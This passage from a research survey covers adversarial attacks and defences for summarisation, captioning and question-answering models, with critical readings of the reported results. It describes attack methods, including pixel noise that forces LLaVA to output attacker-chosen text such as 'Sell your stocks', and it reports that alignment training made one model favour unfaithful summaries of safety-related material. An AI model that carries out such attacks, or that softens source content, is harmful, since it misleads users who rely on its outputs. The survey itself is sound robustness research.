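According to *Precisely the Point*, the change in the aeroplane case does "not alter the meaning". In its new summary, BART wrote that two aeroplanes had crashed and that one had landed safely on its roof. The roof and the exact number are invented, but the plural is correct because the altered source is also plural. A defence that trains the model to keep writing "a light aircraft" would correct the inventions but also teach the model to ignore the plural.

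In this way, training for an unchanged summary can turn oversensitivity into overstability. The bonfire case may already be an example. An article said that strong winds had pushed a fire towards a ski resort, and the attack changed the fire to a "bonfire". SSTIA's summary repeated "bonfire", while DASum's said "wildfire", a word no longer in the article. Chen and colleagues understandably count this as a success, since hundreds of homes were under evacuation orders and a reader would suspect that "bonfire" was a mistake. But a summariser that replaces surprising words with expected ones will also do so when the surprising word is correct.

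Li's paraphrase carries a different risk. The original article described a lake beneath the Antarctic ice that had been isolated from the surface for 15 million years, and the paraphrase omitted the isolation. If the reference summary had mentioned it, training on the paraphrase with that reference would teach the model to state something that its source doesn't contain. XSum's references already encourage this habit, and careless paraphrases would make it worse. In the actual example, the original summary didn't mention the isolation and remained correct. The summary that Li's attack produced was false, since it warned of contamination and unknown dangers that neither version of the article mentions.

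Wu and colleagues also tested AdvSeq on dialogue, which gives some evidence on overstability. The model had to assign probabilities to replies that either followed from the conversation or contradicted it. After AdvSeq training, the perplexity of the replies that followed fell from 22.2 to 21.0, meaning that they became more probable, while that of the contradictory replies hardly changed, at 15.9 compared with 16.1. Wu and colleagues explain that AdvSeq learns only from consistent examples, so it doesn't help the model to recognise contradictions. But AdvSeq training doesn't always stop a model from responding to changed facts. When the researchers' attack on a biography table turned Adam Darski, born in June, into Damien Darski, born in April, the trained model copied the new name and month correctly.

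The researchers took precautions. SummAttacker spares names and places and filters out antonyms, but neither rule would stop it from swapping "wildfire" for "bonfire", and Chen and colleagues don't mention any protection for numbers or dates. AdvSwap picks replacements whose embeddings are close to the original word's, but words with opposite meanings can also be close together, as Wang and Bansal found with "domestic" and "foreign". For their word-swap attack, Wu and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether the altered sentences agreed with the originals. The score was 83.6 out of 100, which suggests that a noticeable minority did not.

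Chen and colleagues had three PhD students rate 100 original and 100 altered documents from each dataset for meaning and grammar on a scale from 1 to 5. The originals scored 4.4 for meaning, and the altered versions scored 4.1 (Gigaword) and 4.0 (CNN/Daily Mail). These scores suggest that the altered text makes sense, but they are weaker evidence that it means the same as the original. The sentence about Obama's party, for example, makes sense and would presumably score high. An automatic comparison rated the similarity of each pair at about 0.95 out of 1, but changing one word in 70 will seldom affect such a score much, whichever word it is.

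A direct test would be to change a fact in the source and check whether the summary changes with it. Wu, Chen and Li report no such test for summaries. It would be fairly easy to run, because a researcher who swaps one date or name for another knows what the new summary should contain.

### Training on a model's own unfaithful summaries

Recent research on faithfulness mostly uses complete summaries written by language models and, like FRSUM, leaves the source unchanged, so it isn't adversarial training in the strict sense. But it addresses the same failure, and its bad examples are mistakes that models really make. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that artificially corrupted summaries miss much of the variety of errors in large models' output.

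The usual technique is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of summaries of the same document. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses it with preferences drawn from several automatic scores. Written as a quantity to minimise, and slightly simplified, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[f(y_w) - f(y_l)]\big)$$

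Here $f$ is the log probability that the model gives to a summary, $y_w$ is the preferred summary and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model gives the faithful summary a log probability of −40 and the unfaithful one −35, the loss is 0.97. If training reverses the difference, the loss falls to 0.47. Standard DPO measures both log probabilities relative to those of the starting model, which discourages the trained model from drifting too far from it.

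Researchers differ mainly in how they obtain the pairs:

- *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) has a model summarise hospital notes as discharge instructions, and a detector then guides it in revising the result. The revision becomes the preferred summary and the first attempt the rejected one. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote which summary check the finished models' output, an important precaution when a detector has guided the training.
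- *TrueBrief* (2026) trains small language models with several rejected summaries for each preferred one, on the theory that a model learns more from seeing several ways to go wrong.
- *SCOPE* (2025) builds its preferences without human labels and evaluates the result with entailment scores and a language model as judge.

A preference between whole summaries doesn't show which words are wrong, and most of a rejected summary may be true. Span-level fine-tuning targets the errors themselves. Several language models write summaries, GPT-4o marks the unsupported spans, and a model is then trained against those spans in one of three ways. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the marked words. Task vector negation trains a copy of the model on unfaithful output and subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original model. Unlikelihood training, which worked best, penalises each marked word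 by $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the word's probability. The penalty is 2.30 for a word with a probability of 0.9 but only 0.11 for one with a probability of 0.1, so training concentrates on errors the model is likely to repeat. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* reports that all three methods improved faithfulness.

The danger is that the model learns to say less. Shorter summaries have fewer chances to be wrong, so a judge that scores only faithfulness will tend to rate them higher. Revision creates a similar incentive if the model corrects false sentences by deleting them. This could be serious in medical summaries, since a discharge note can omit a drug interaction and still be faithful to the hospital record. Developers therefore need to measure length and the share of important facts covered, as well as faithfulness, and preferably compare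 summaries of equal length when they build the pairs.

The judge can also be wrong. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier training stage in which a model learned to repeat phrases or hallucinate because its teacher model still gave such output high scores. The researchers corrected this with DPO, using only pairs of summaries in which GPT-4.1 judged one clearly better. This reportedly reduced hallucinations, but it replaces one automatic judge with another. Using several scores at once should make it harder for a model to exploit the flaws in any one of them, unless the scores share those flaws.

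Preparing the training data takes computation, because each document needs at least two summaries, a verdict on them and in some cases a revision before training begins. Using several rejected summaries per document takes more. DPO avoids the need for the separate reward model that reinforcement learning often requires. The clinical method also moves revision into training, so the finished model can write its summary in one pass.

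Preference training for other purposes can even reduce faithfulness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tracks how a language model scores faithful and unfaithful summaries of the same text during general alignment training, which is meant to make a model helpful and safe. On safety-related material, DPO shifted the scores towards the unfaithful summaries, and a later stage of reinforcement learning didn't reverse this. On other material, DPO had little effect, and by the end of training the model favoured faithful summaries more strongly than before. An average over all topics would largely have hidden the problem. Developers who train for faithfulness after alignment should therefore include documents about crime, weapons or illness among the test cases, since an aligned model may soften their content.

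## Controlled experiments in image captioning and visual question answering

A caption can be wrong because someone altered the pixels, or because the model named an object that isn't in an unaltered photograph. Altered pixels exploit the model's oversensitivity, since the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers have mostly responded with noise training of the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into vectors for the language model. Invented objects come largely from the language side of the model, like the fork that Rohrbach and colleagues traced to the preceding words. Remedies for these errors change the captions the model learns from.

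### Altering pixels to change a caption

Show-and-Fool, a white-box attack from 2018, lets the attacker choose the caption or some of its words. In one version, the attacker picks a whole sentence, and the method searches for faint noise that makes each word of it the model's most probable next word. In the other, the attacker picks only keywords, such as "dog" and "frisbee", and the method tries to place each one at whichever position requires the smallest change, leaving the rest of the sentence to the model. Both versions also penalise the size of the change to the image.

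AICAttack, the black-box captioning attack in Li's thesis, uses an evolutionary search to find damaging pixel values. Li retrained an older captioning model on some of the attacked images and COCO, a standard collection of photographs with several human captions each.

| Training data | Change in clean BLEU-1 | BLEU-1 points lost under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All of COCO + 1,000 adversarial images | −0.013 | 59.1 → 58.3 |
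| 5% of COCO + 100 adversarial images | +3.25 | 21.6 → 4.3 |

The first row suggests that 1,000 images were too few to matter. The usual COCO training set has 113,287 images, so the adversarial share would be about 0.9%. In Li's experiments on text, clean scores began to fall at a much higher share, 30%.

The second row shows an apparent success, but it is odd that the clean score rises by more than three points when the share of adversarial images is still only about 1.7%. The attack also did much less damage to the model trained on 5% of the data, even before retraining, perhaps because that model had less performance to lose. In Li's table, it also has a higher BLEU-2 score than the model trained on all the data. Chance differences between training runs, or an error in the table, could explain as much of this as the adversarial images do.

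### Making the vision encoder robust

Many vision-language models share a weak point in their vision encoder. The open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use different language models but the same CLIP vision encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed adversarial noise for OpenFlamingo and tested the altered images on LLaVA. LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO captions fell from 115.5 to 25.5. An attacker can therefore do serious harm to LLaVA without having access to it. Because the encoder is shared, a developer who repairs it can protect both models.

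The first method for doing so was TeCoA (2023). It fine-tunes CLIP's encoder on ImageNet photographs, which come with class labels:

1. Turn every class name into a short text such as "A photo of a horse", and encode the texts with CLIP's text encoder. These vectors stay fixed.
2. Take a photograph and use projected gradient descent to find noise that makes its features resemble the wrong texts.
3. Update the vision encoder so that the altered photograph matches the right text again.

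If $\phi(z)$ stands for the features of the altered image $z$, $t_k$ for the vector of class $k$, and $y$ for the right class, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,t_k)}}$$

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this. The loss uses only the ImageNet classes, so features that matter for anything else can drift. It also depends only on the direction of the feature vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so TeCoA's loss is the same for both, but the language model receives the full vector and may respond quite differently to one twice as long.

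Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains the new one to give an altered image the features that the original gave the unaltered one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

In the example above, moving from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a loss of 25. The allowed set includes the unaltered image, so a small loss also keeps the features of clean images close to the old ones. Because the language model was trained on CLIP's features, this closeness lets a developer swap in the FARE encoder without retraining anything else. FARE training uses ten steps of projected gradient descent per image and two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

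Two later methods build on the idea of a replacement encoder. Sim-CLIP also keeps the robust features near CLIP's originals, using a "siamese" design that compares two versions of an image. AdPO uses preference optimisation to train the encoder so that the model prefers the right output on a clean image and rejects the output that an altered image would produce.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder from the FARE experiments. The number after an encoder's name is the $\varepsilon$ used in training, in units of 1/255. The attack used an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255. VQAv2 is a large set of questions about photographs.

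| Vision encoder | COCO CIDEr, clean | COCO CIDEr, attacked | VQAv2 accuracy, clean (%) | VQAv2 accuracy, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE loses much less clean performance than TeCoA and gives about the same protection, or better. But an attack still removes more than half of FARE-4's score on both tasks. The loss in clean accuracy also varies between datasets. On TextVQA, where the model has to read writing in the picture, FARE-4 lowered clean accuracy from 37.1% to 27.6%, a loss of a quarter, compared with a twelfth on VQAv2. One possible reason is that an encoder that learns to ignore small changes loses fine detail first, and small print consists of fine detail.

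The robust encoders did much better against an attacker who wants one particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." for a picture of a train, on 25 images each. The attack always succeeded with the original CLIP, even at 2/255, but never with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 at either 2/255 or 4/255. It ran for 10,000 steps per image. The same attack with 500 steps was much less successful and would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

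A model can resist an attack and still describe the image incorrectly. With TeCoA-4, LLaVA described the train in one attacked image as a bus at a gas station and the horse in another as a dog. With FARE-4, it identified both the train and the horse correctly.

### Removing the constraint

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to CLIP's original features limits how robust an encoder can become. They took publicly available encoders that had never been required to match CLIP and trained LLaVA with them in the standard two stages. Stage 1 trains the connection between the encoder and the language model on image–text pairs. Stage 2, instruction tuning, trains both that connection and the language model on questions and instructions about images.

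Training LLaVA takes a lot of computation, so they first screened the encoders. They fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and tested whether the mapped features could still be used to recognise objects under attack. Encoders adversarially pretrained on web-scale image–text pairs did well, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet did poorly.

The full results agreed with the screening. The caption scores below are averaged over COCO and Flickr30k, and the answer scores over four question sets. The attack has an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 and runs in stages. It tries several reference captions or answers, drops images the model has already failed on, and attacks the rest again with higher numerical precision. AdvXLCLIP-L is an encoder the same size as CLIP's, pretrained adversarially on web data.

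| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean (%) | Answers, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
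| CLIP with adversarial instruction tuning | 54.8 | <1 | 36.6 | <1 |

The paper's headline gains of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points in answer accuracy are the differences between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE in the two attacked columns. These gains are large, and AdvXLCLIP-L also beats FARE on clean images. AdPO did better than FARE but was similarly limited under the strong attack.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the strength of the attack, so testing a defence only against a simpler attack can overstate how well it works. When a simpler attack with the same $\varepsilon$ replaced the stronger one, FARE's caption average rose from 13.0 to 39.0, and the undefended CLIP model's accuracy on VQAv2 rose from zero to 26%.

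The constraint is less clearly the cause of FARE's weaker results. AdvXLCLIP-L did not have to match CLIP's features, but it was also trained adversarially on a very large and varied collection of images with text, whereas FARE was trained on two passes through ImageNet. The ImageNet-only encoder in the table had no such constraint either, and it did worse than FARE, although it is also a smaller network.

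Malik and colleagues' results also suggest that the training data matters. AdvXL-G is a robust encoder that had web-scale pretraining and then a further round of adversarial training on ImageNet. It scored 85.7 on clean captions and 34.4 under attack, both below AdvXLCLIP-L, and its accuracy on TextVQA was 22.6%, compared with 39.0% for AdvXLCLIP-L. The extra training on narrow data seems to have removed abilities that ImageNet's labels don't require, such as reading.

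*Double Visual Defense* found signs of the same thing in plain image classification. Fine-tuning with TeCoA at 2/255 raised CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 80.1%, but lowered it from 70.8% to 32.5% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. Adversarial pretraining on web data did better, with 46.1% on ImageNet-A. Its accuracy on ImageNet under attack was also higher, at 60.0% compared with 42.5% for the best TeCoA model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the pretrained encoder was also larger. Its 46.1% is still far below ordinary CLIP's 70.8%, so the claim of "little-to-no cost" holds better for some kinds of image than for others.

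*Double Visual Defense* estimates that adversarial pretraining adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary CLIP training, which already takes a great deal. To save some of this, its own encoder was trained first on small images with two attack steps, then on larger ones with three and four. A developer who uses a published robust encoder avoids the pretraining but still has to train the rest of the model around it. FARE takes less computation and remains the option for someone with a finished model and little computing power.

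### Whether training on the task needs a robust encoder first

FARE and the pretrained encoders learn to resist noise before they are used for captioning. Adversarial instruction tuning instead trains the model on the task itself. The attacker adds noise that maximises the loss on the whole caption or answer, and the model learns to produce the correct words despite it. Malik and colleagues used three attack steps at 4/255 during stage 2 and kept the vision encoder fixed.

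With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this made everything worse. The clean caption average fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Scores under the strong attack were already near zero, but under a weaker attack at 4/255, caption scores fell from 9.6 to 3.3 and answer accuracy fell from 14.0% to 8.4%. *Double Visual Defense* reports "a completely crashed model" from an independent attempt at the same thing.

With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points of answer accuracy under the strong attack. It did not help under the weaker attack at 4/255, where the caption average went from 81.5 to 81.2 and answer accuracy stayed at 43.0%. The caption gain is small, and with 500 images per dataset, chance could account for a fair part of it. The gain in answer accuracy is more convincing because it appeared on all four question sets.

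The paper reports that the training lowered clean answer accuracy by 2.4 points and the clean caption average by 4.0. But the clean scores it lists for the two caption datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8 rather than 92.1, which would make the loss 7.3. One of these figures must be wrong. If the larger loss is correct, captioning lost almost four points on ordinary images for each point gained under a strong attack, a poor tradeoff unless attacks are common.

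Malik and colleagues compared the features that reach the language model from a clean image and from its attacked version, and the result helps explain why the encoder matters so much. The cosine similarity was 0.53 for CLIP and about 0.95 for the robust model. With CLIP, the language model therefore has to write the right caption from features that have lost much of their connection with the picture. It can lower its loss by relying less on the image and more on which captions are common, which would also damage clean captions. That last step is conjecture, but it fits the collapse of the clean scores.

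So this kind of defence does seem to need robustness to generic noise first, but there are two reasons not to generalise the result too far. First, the detailed results include CLIP runs only with the vision encoder frozen, so training could not repair the component that was failing. These runs show that a language model can't compensate for a fragile encoder, but not that task-level training of the whole system must fail. Second, when the encoder was already robust, letting it change lowered the caption average under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1, but that may only mean that a short round of tuning spoils features that took long pretraining to acquire.

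The other reason is that both stages use bounded pixel noise. They differ in the loss that directs the noise, and neither includes examples built from a known weakness of captioning, such as objects that usually appear together. The reading-comprehension experiments did not depend on earlier noise training. Distractors worked as training data for ordinary models, probably because they leave the sentence containing the answer intact, so the model can still find it. Noise on an image damages the evidence before it reaches the language model.

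Adding random noise to the attacked image before it reaches CLIP also helps, and it requires no training and little computation. It raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 and made the ordinary model's scores comparable with those of the robust ones. The defence still worked when the attacker expected noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't extend to fully white-box adaptive attacks. Telling the model in its prompt that the image might be altered hardly helped.

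### What noise training does to ordinary pictures

Photographs taken in fog or with a shaky hand are much more common than adversarial noise, and robust encoders often handle them worse than CLIP does. Malik and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to COCO images at five levels of severity. These are the percentages of the CIDEr score lost between the mildest level and the most severe one:

| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
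|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14 | 84 | 61 |
| Contrast | 31 | 94 | 95 |
| Motion blur | 22 | 61 | 47 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 34 | 56 | 31 |
| JPEG compression | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The paper emphasises that AdvXLCLIP-L is more robust than FARE, which is true in most rows. But AdvXLCLIP-L lost more than ordinary CLIP on 10 of the 15 corruptions, and FARE lost more than CLIP on 13. Fog and low contrast leave only faint differences between an object and its background, and an encoder that has learned to ignore faint differences will miss them. This is another example of the conflict between oversensitivity and overstability. The results also go against the suggestion from CIFAR10 that training on pixel noise helps with natural-looking changes, at least for these encoders and this task.

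Noise training doesn't fix object hallucination either. In POPE, a widely used test for it, models answer yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the picture, and their answers are scored by F1. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common ones, or from those that often accompany the objects in the picture. The last kind is called "adversarial", although the images are unaltered.

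| Encoder and training | Random objects | Objects that often go together | Mean of all three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.8 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| FARE | 78.6 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 75.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 85.4 | 81.0 | 83.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 87.4 | 81.8 | 84.8 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that training for robustness "improves semantic grounding rather than degrading it". This is correct relative to FARE, but every robust model scores below ordinary CLIP. Adversarial instruction tuning (last row) almost closed the gap with CLIP on random objects, but the model remained more than three points behind on objects that often appear together, which a model would wrongly report because of learned associations.

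Combining two encoders doesn't avoid the trade-off, because an attacker only needs to mislead the weaker one. A LLaVA model with both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP matched the CLIP-only model on clean image captioning and POPE, but its COCO score under a 4/255 attack was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone.

### Training against invented objects

Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, tried to stop captioning models from mentioning absent objects just because they often accompany the objects in the picture. Their title picture shows a man on a beach with a clock. Ordinary captioning models described him with a surfboard or a frisbee, because people on beaches typically have those in the training captions. Biten and colleagues reasoned that models could not learn such associations if every object appeared with every other equally often.

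They first gave the captioning model a list of the objects in the picture as extra input, alongside the visual features. During training the list came from human labels, and in testing from an object detector. This made it possible to alter the list and the caption together:

1. Remove adjectives, so that "A small black cat is sitting on top of an old table" becomes "A cat is sitting on top of a table".
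2. Choose one object in the caption and replace it with another. "A person is playing with a dog" may become "a fork is playing with a dog".
3. Make the same replacement in the list of objects, and train the model to write the new caption.

The model received the original caption half the time and an altered one otherwise. The adjectives have to be removed because "small" and "black" may not describe the new object.

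There were three ways to choose the replacement object. Uniform sampling gives every object the same chance. Inverse sampling favours objects that rarely appear with the one that stays in the caption. For example, if dogs appear with people 60% of the time, with frisbees 30% and with clocks 10%, the weights are 1/0.6, 1/0.3 and 1/0.1, so people have an 11% chance of being chosen, frisbees 22% and clocks 67%. The model could then learn a new bias towards putting clocks next to dogs. The third method, co-occurrence updating, therefore adjusts the counts after every replacement, so that a pair becomes less likely to be chosen again as it gets more common.

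The results below are for two captioning models, UpDown and AoA, on 5,000 test images. CHAIR measures invented objects, so lower is better.

| Training | UpDown CHAIR per sentence (%) | UpDown CIDEr | AoA CHAIR per sentence (%) | AoA CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1 | 108.4 | 9.1 | 111.0 |
| Object list only | 6.4 | 112.7 | 7.1 | 110.0 |
| List + uniform sampling | 6.3 | 112.4 | 6.2 | 111.4 |
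| List + inverse sampling | 6.2 | 112.6 | 6.5 | 112.0 |
| List + co-occurrence updating | 5.9 | 110.7 | 6.2 | 111.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the object list rather than the altered captions. For UpDown, the list reduced hallucination by 3.7 points and the best augmentation reduced it by another 0.5, or 25 captions out of 5,000. The augmentation helped AoA somewhat more, cutting another 0.9 points after the list cut 2.0. It didn't lower either model's CIDEr score much, or make the output noticeably less distinctive by a separate measure.

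The detector's mistakes limited the method. When Biten and colleagues supplied correct object lists at test time, co-occurrence updating lowered AoA's rate from 4.4% to 2.7% and UpDown's from 4.5% to 3.6%. These reductions were larger than those with the detector's lists, probably because the training teaches the model to rely on the list. When "person" is changed to "fork", the visual features still show a person, so the model can produce the right caption only by using the list.

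Removing one input at a time confirms that the training improved UpDown's use of the list of labels, not its use of the image. Without visual features, UpDown invented objects in 35.8% of captions after training with the list alone, but in 20.2% after co-occurrence updating. When the list was removed instead, updating raised the rate slightly, from 9.2% to 9.8%. A current vision-language model, which receives no such list, would need a different version of the method, perhaps with edited images in place of edited labels.

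Still, the design has an advantage over noise training because the right output changes with the input, as it does when Chen and colleagues train on antonyms or Welbl and colleagues train on questions that no longer have an answer. The preference training used against unfaithful summaries could also target invented objects. The preferred beach caption would mention the clock, and the rejected one would mention a surfboard. As with summaries, developers would have to check that the model hasn't just learned to say less.

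### Answering from the question alone

In visual question answering, the equivalent habit is to answer "yellow" for any banana. Adversarial regularisation tries to remove it, but the word "adversarial" here refers to a contest between two parts of a network, and nobody alters the inputs. A second branch tries to guess the answer from the encoded question without the image. The question encoder then learns to help the main model and to hinder this branch:

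$$L = L_{\text{answer}} - \lambda L_{\text{question only}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the branch gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 when "yellow" is the recorded answer, its loss is 0.11. If the encoder removes enough information about the question to lower that probability to 0.5, the branch's loss rises to 0.69, and the encoder's total loss falls by 0.58 times $\lambda$. The main model then has to get the colour from the photograph.

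In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, Grand and Belinkov (2019) examined the method's side effects. It reached the best score at the time on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test questions. But it made training unstable and sharply lowered accuracy on questions that resembled the training data. It helped mainly on yes-or-no questions and hurt performance on questions with many possible answers. Phasing in the penalty reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

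They also observed that the regularised models relied too much on the image and missed important cues in the question. This follows from the loss. The question "What colour is the banana?" makes "yellow" more likely than "green", which is the bias the training is meant to remove, but it also makes both far more likely than "two" or "yes", and the model needs that information. The question-only branch benefits from both kinds of information, so the penalty applies to both. VQAv2 addresses the same bias through its data, by pairing a question with two similar photographs that have different answers. A model trained on a green banana and a yellow one can still use all the information in the question, but it must also use the image to get both answers right.

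## Adversarial examples written by people

Automatic attacks produce training examples only for weaknesses that someone has already thought of. Jia and Liang, for example, suspected that models were matching words and designed AddSent to exploit this. Alternatively, people can look for failures themselves by writing questions that the model answers immediately. Researchers call this adversarial data collection, or human-and-model-in-the-loop collection.

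### How the collection works

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected 36,000 questions about Wikipedia passages in this way:

1. A crowdworker reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the answer in the text.
2. The model answers the question immediately.
3. If the model's answer scores an F1 above 40% against the highlighted one, the model wins and the worker tries again. The threshold is low so that harmless differences don't count as failures.
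4. If the model loses, the question goes into the dataset. Three other people then try to answer each validation and test question, which stays only if at least one of them gives a matching answer.

The check in step 4 matters because a question that nobody can answer also defeats the model. Between 12% and 17% of the checked questions failed, depending on which model the workers were trying to beat. Bartolo and colleagues didn't check the training questions individually, although they removed all work by people whose questions failed more than half the time. A fair number of training questions may therefore have doubtful answers.

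The questions people wrote were more varied than any single automatic attack would produce. Bartolo and colleagues read 100 questions from each dataset. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of those written to fool BiDAF. The rest required recognising a paraphrase, comparing two things, combining facts from several sentences or knowing something the passage left out. Writers found these weaknesses with little guidance beyond a hint to avoid the passage's own words.

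### Weak and strong opponents

Bartolo and colleagues collected three sets of 10,000 training questions, each written to fool a different model. BiDAF was the weakest of the three models and RoBERTa the strongest. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set alone. The first row uses 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The last column shows F1 on Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to fool a model.

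| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool the older, weaker BiDAF improved its performance on the hardest test almost as much as training it on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself, and lowered its SQuAD score by 2.8 points rather than 10.7. Old adversarial data can therefore remain useful for training even after it has become too easy as a test.

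Bartolo and colleagues eliminated the loss on SQuAD by mixing 10,000 adversarial questions into the full SQuAD training set, so that about 10% of the training questions were adversarial. Adding the questions written against RoBERTa raised the SQuAD score from 86.3 to 86.5 and the score on the hardest test from 26.7 to 45.9. Adding all three adversarial sets, about a quarter of the training data, raised the SQuAD score to 86.9 and the score on the hardest test to 52.7. People scored 73.7 on the hardest test.

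BiDAF learned almost nothing from the same data. After training on the questions written against it, it scored 11.6 on new questions of that kind, and its SQuAD score was 20.9 instead of 54.3. In terms of Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning test, the limit seems to be the model itself, since BERT and RoBERTa could learn from these questions.

Some of the difficulty is specific to one copy of a model. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data with a different random starting point, it scored 26.7 on questions on which the original had scored 5.9. All the scores in the table come from retrained copies, so the measured benefit of adversarial training doesn't include this difference.

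### A randomised comparison

The comparison with SQuAD leaves some doubt about the cause of these gains, because different people wrote SQuAD years earlier under different conditions. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed most of that doubt by assigning writers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a related model), and a third wrote questions with no model present. All 741 writers used the same pool of passages and had the same base pay and nearly the same instructions.

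Random assignment makes careful, careless and inventive writers about equally common in each group, so a difference between the resulting models is probably due to how the questions were collected. However, adversarial writers earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled the model, which could double their pay, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of having a model to fool.

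Kaushik and colleagues drew three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT experiment, with the same number of questions per passage in each set. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the adversarial writers' questions, including those that had failed to fool it. The third came from the ordinary writers. The researchers also added each set to the 23,100 questions they had originally trained BERT on.

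The next table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores in per cent. The averages were calculated for this report from Kaushik and colleagues' individual scores. The three adversarial tests are from *Beat the AI*, and the twelve other sets range from biomedical questions to trivia.

| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial, random sample | 33.5 | 42.6 |
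| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Original data alone | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original + ordinary | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Original + random sample | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original + those that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Training on adversarially written questions raised scores on adversarial tests by eight or nine points compared with training on the same number of ordinary questions. It lowered scores on other tests by an amount that depends on which questions the developer keeps. The random sample lowered the average on those tests by about one point. Keeping only the successful questions lowered that average by between five and six points and gave no extra robustness. In the last row, RoBERTa did worse on the other tests than it did without the new questions.

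One of the twelve sets, DROP, makes the adversarial data look better because its creators also used a model in the loop. Without DROP, a model trained only on the random sample scores 2.6 points below one trained only on ordinary questions, instead of 1.3.

A conventional measure of clean performance would not have shown most of this damage. The model in the last row scored 72.6 on test questions from the same source as the original data, compared with 73.5 for the model trained on the original data alone. Bartolo and colleagues also kept only successful questions but saw no loss after mixing in SQuAD, possibly because they tested the mixed models only on SQuAD and the adversarial sets. Their share of adversarial data was also much lower, at 10% compared with 33%.

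The harm from keeping only successful questions is probably related to question type. Validation samples of equal size contained 148 questions beginning with "when" from ordinary writers, 103 from adversarial writers, and only 50 among the questions that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers noticed BERT was good with dates and avoided asking about them. Training only on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model few examples of a very common type.

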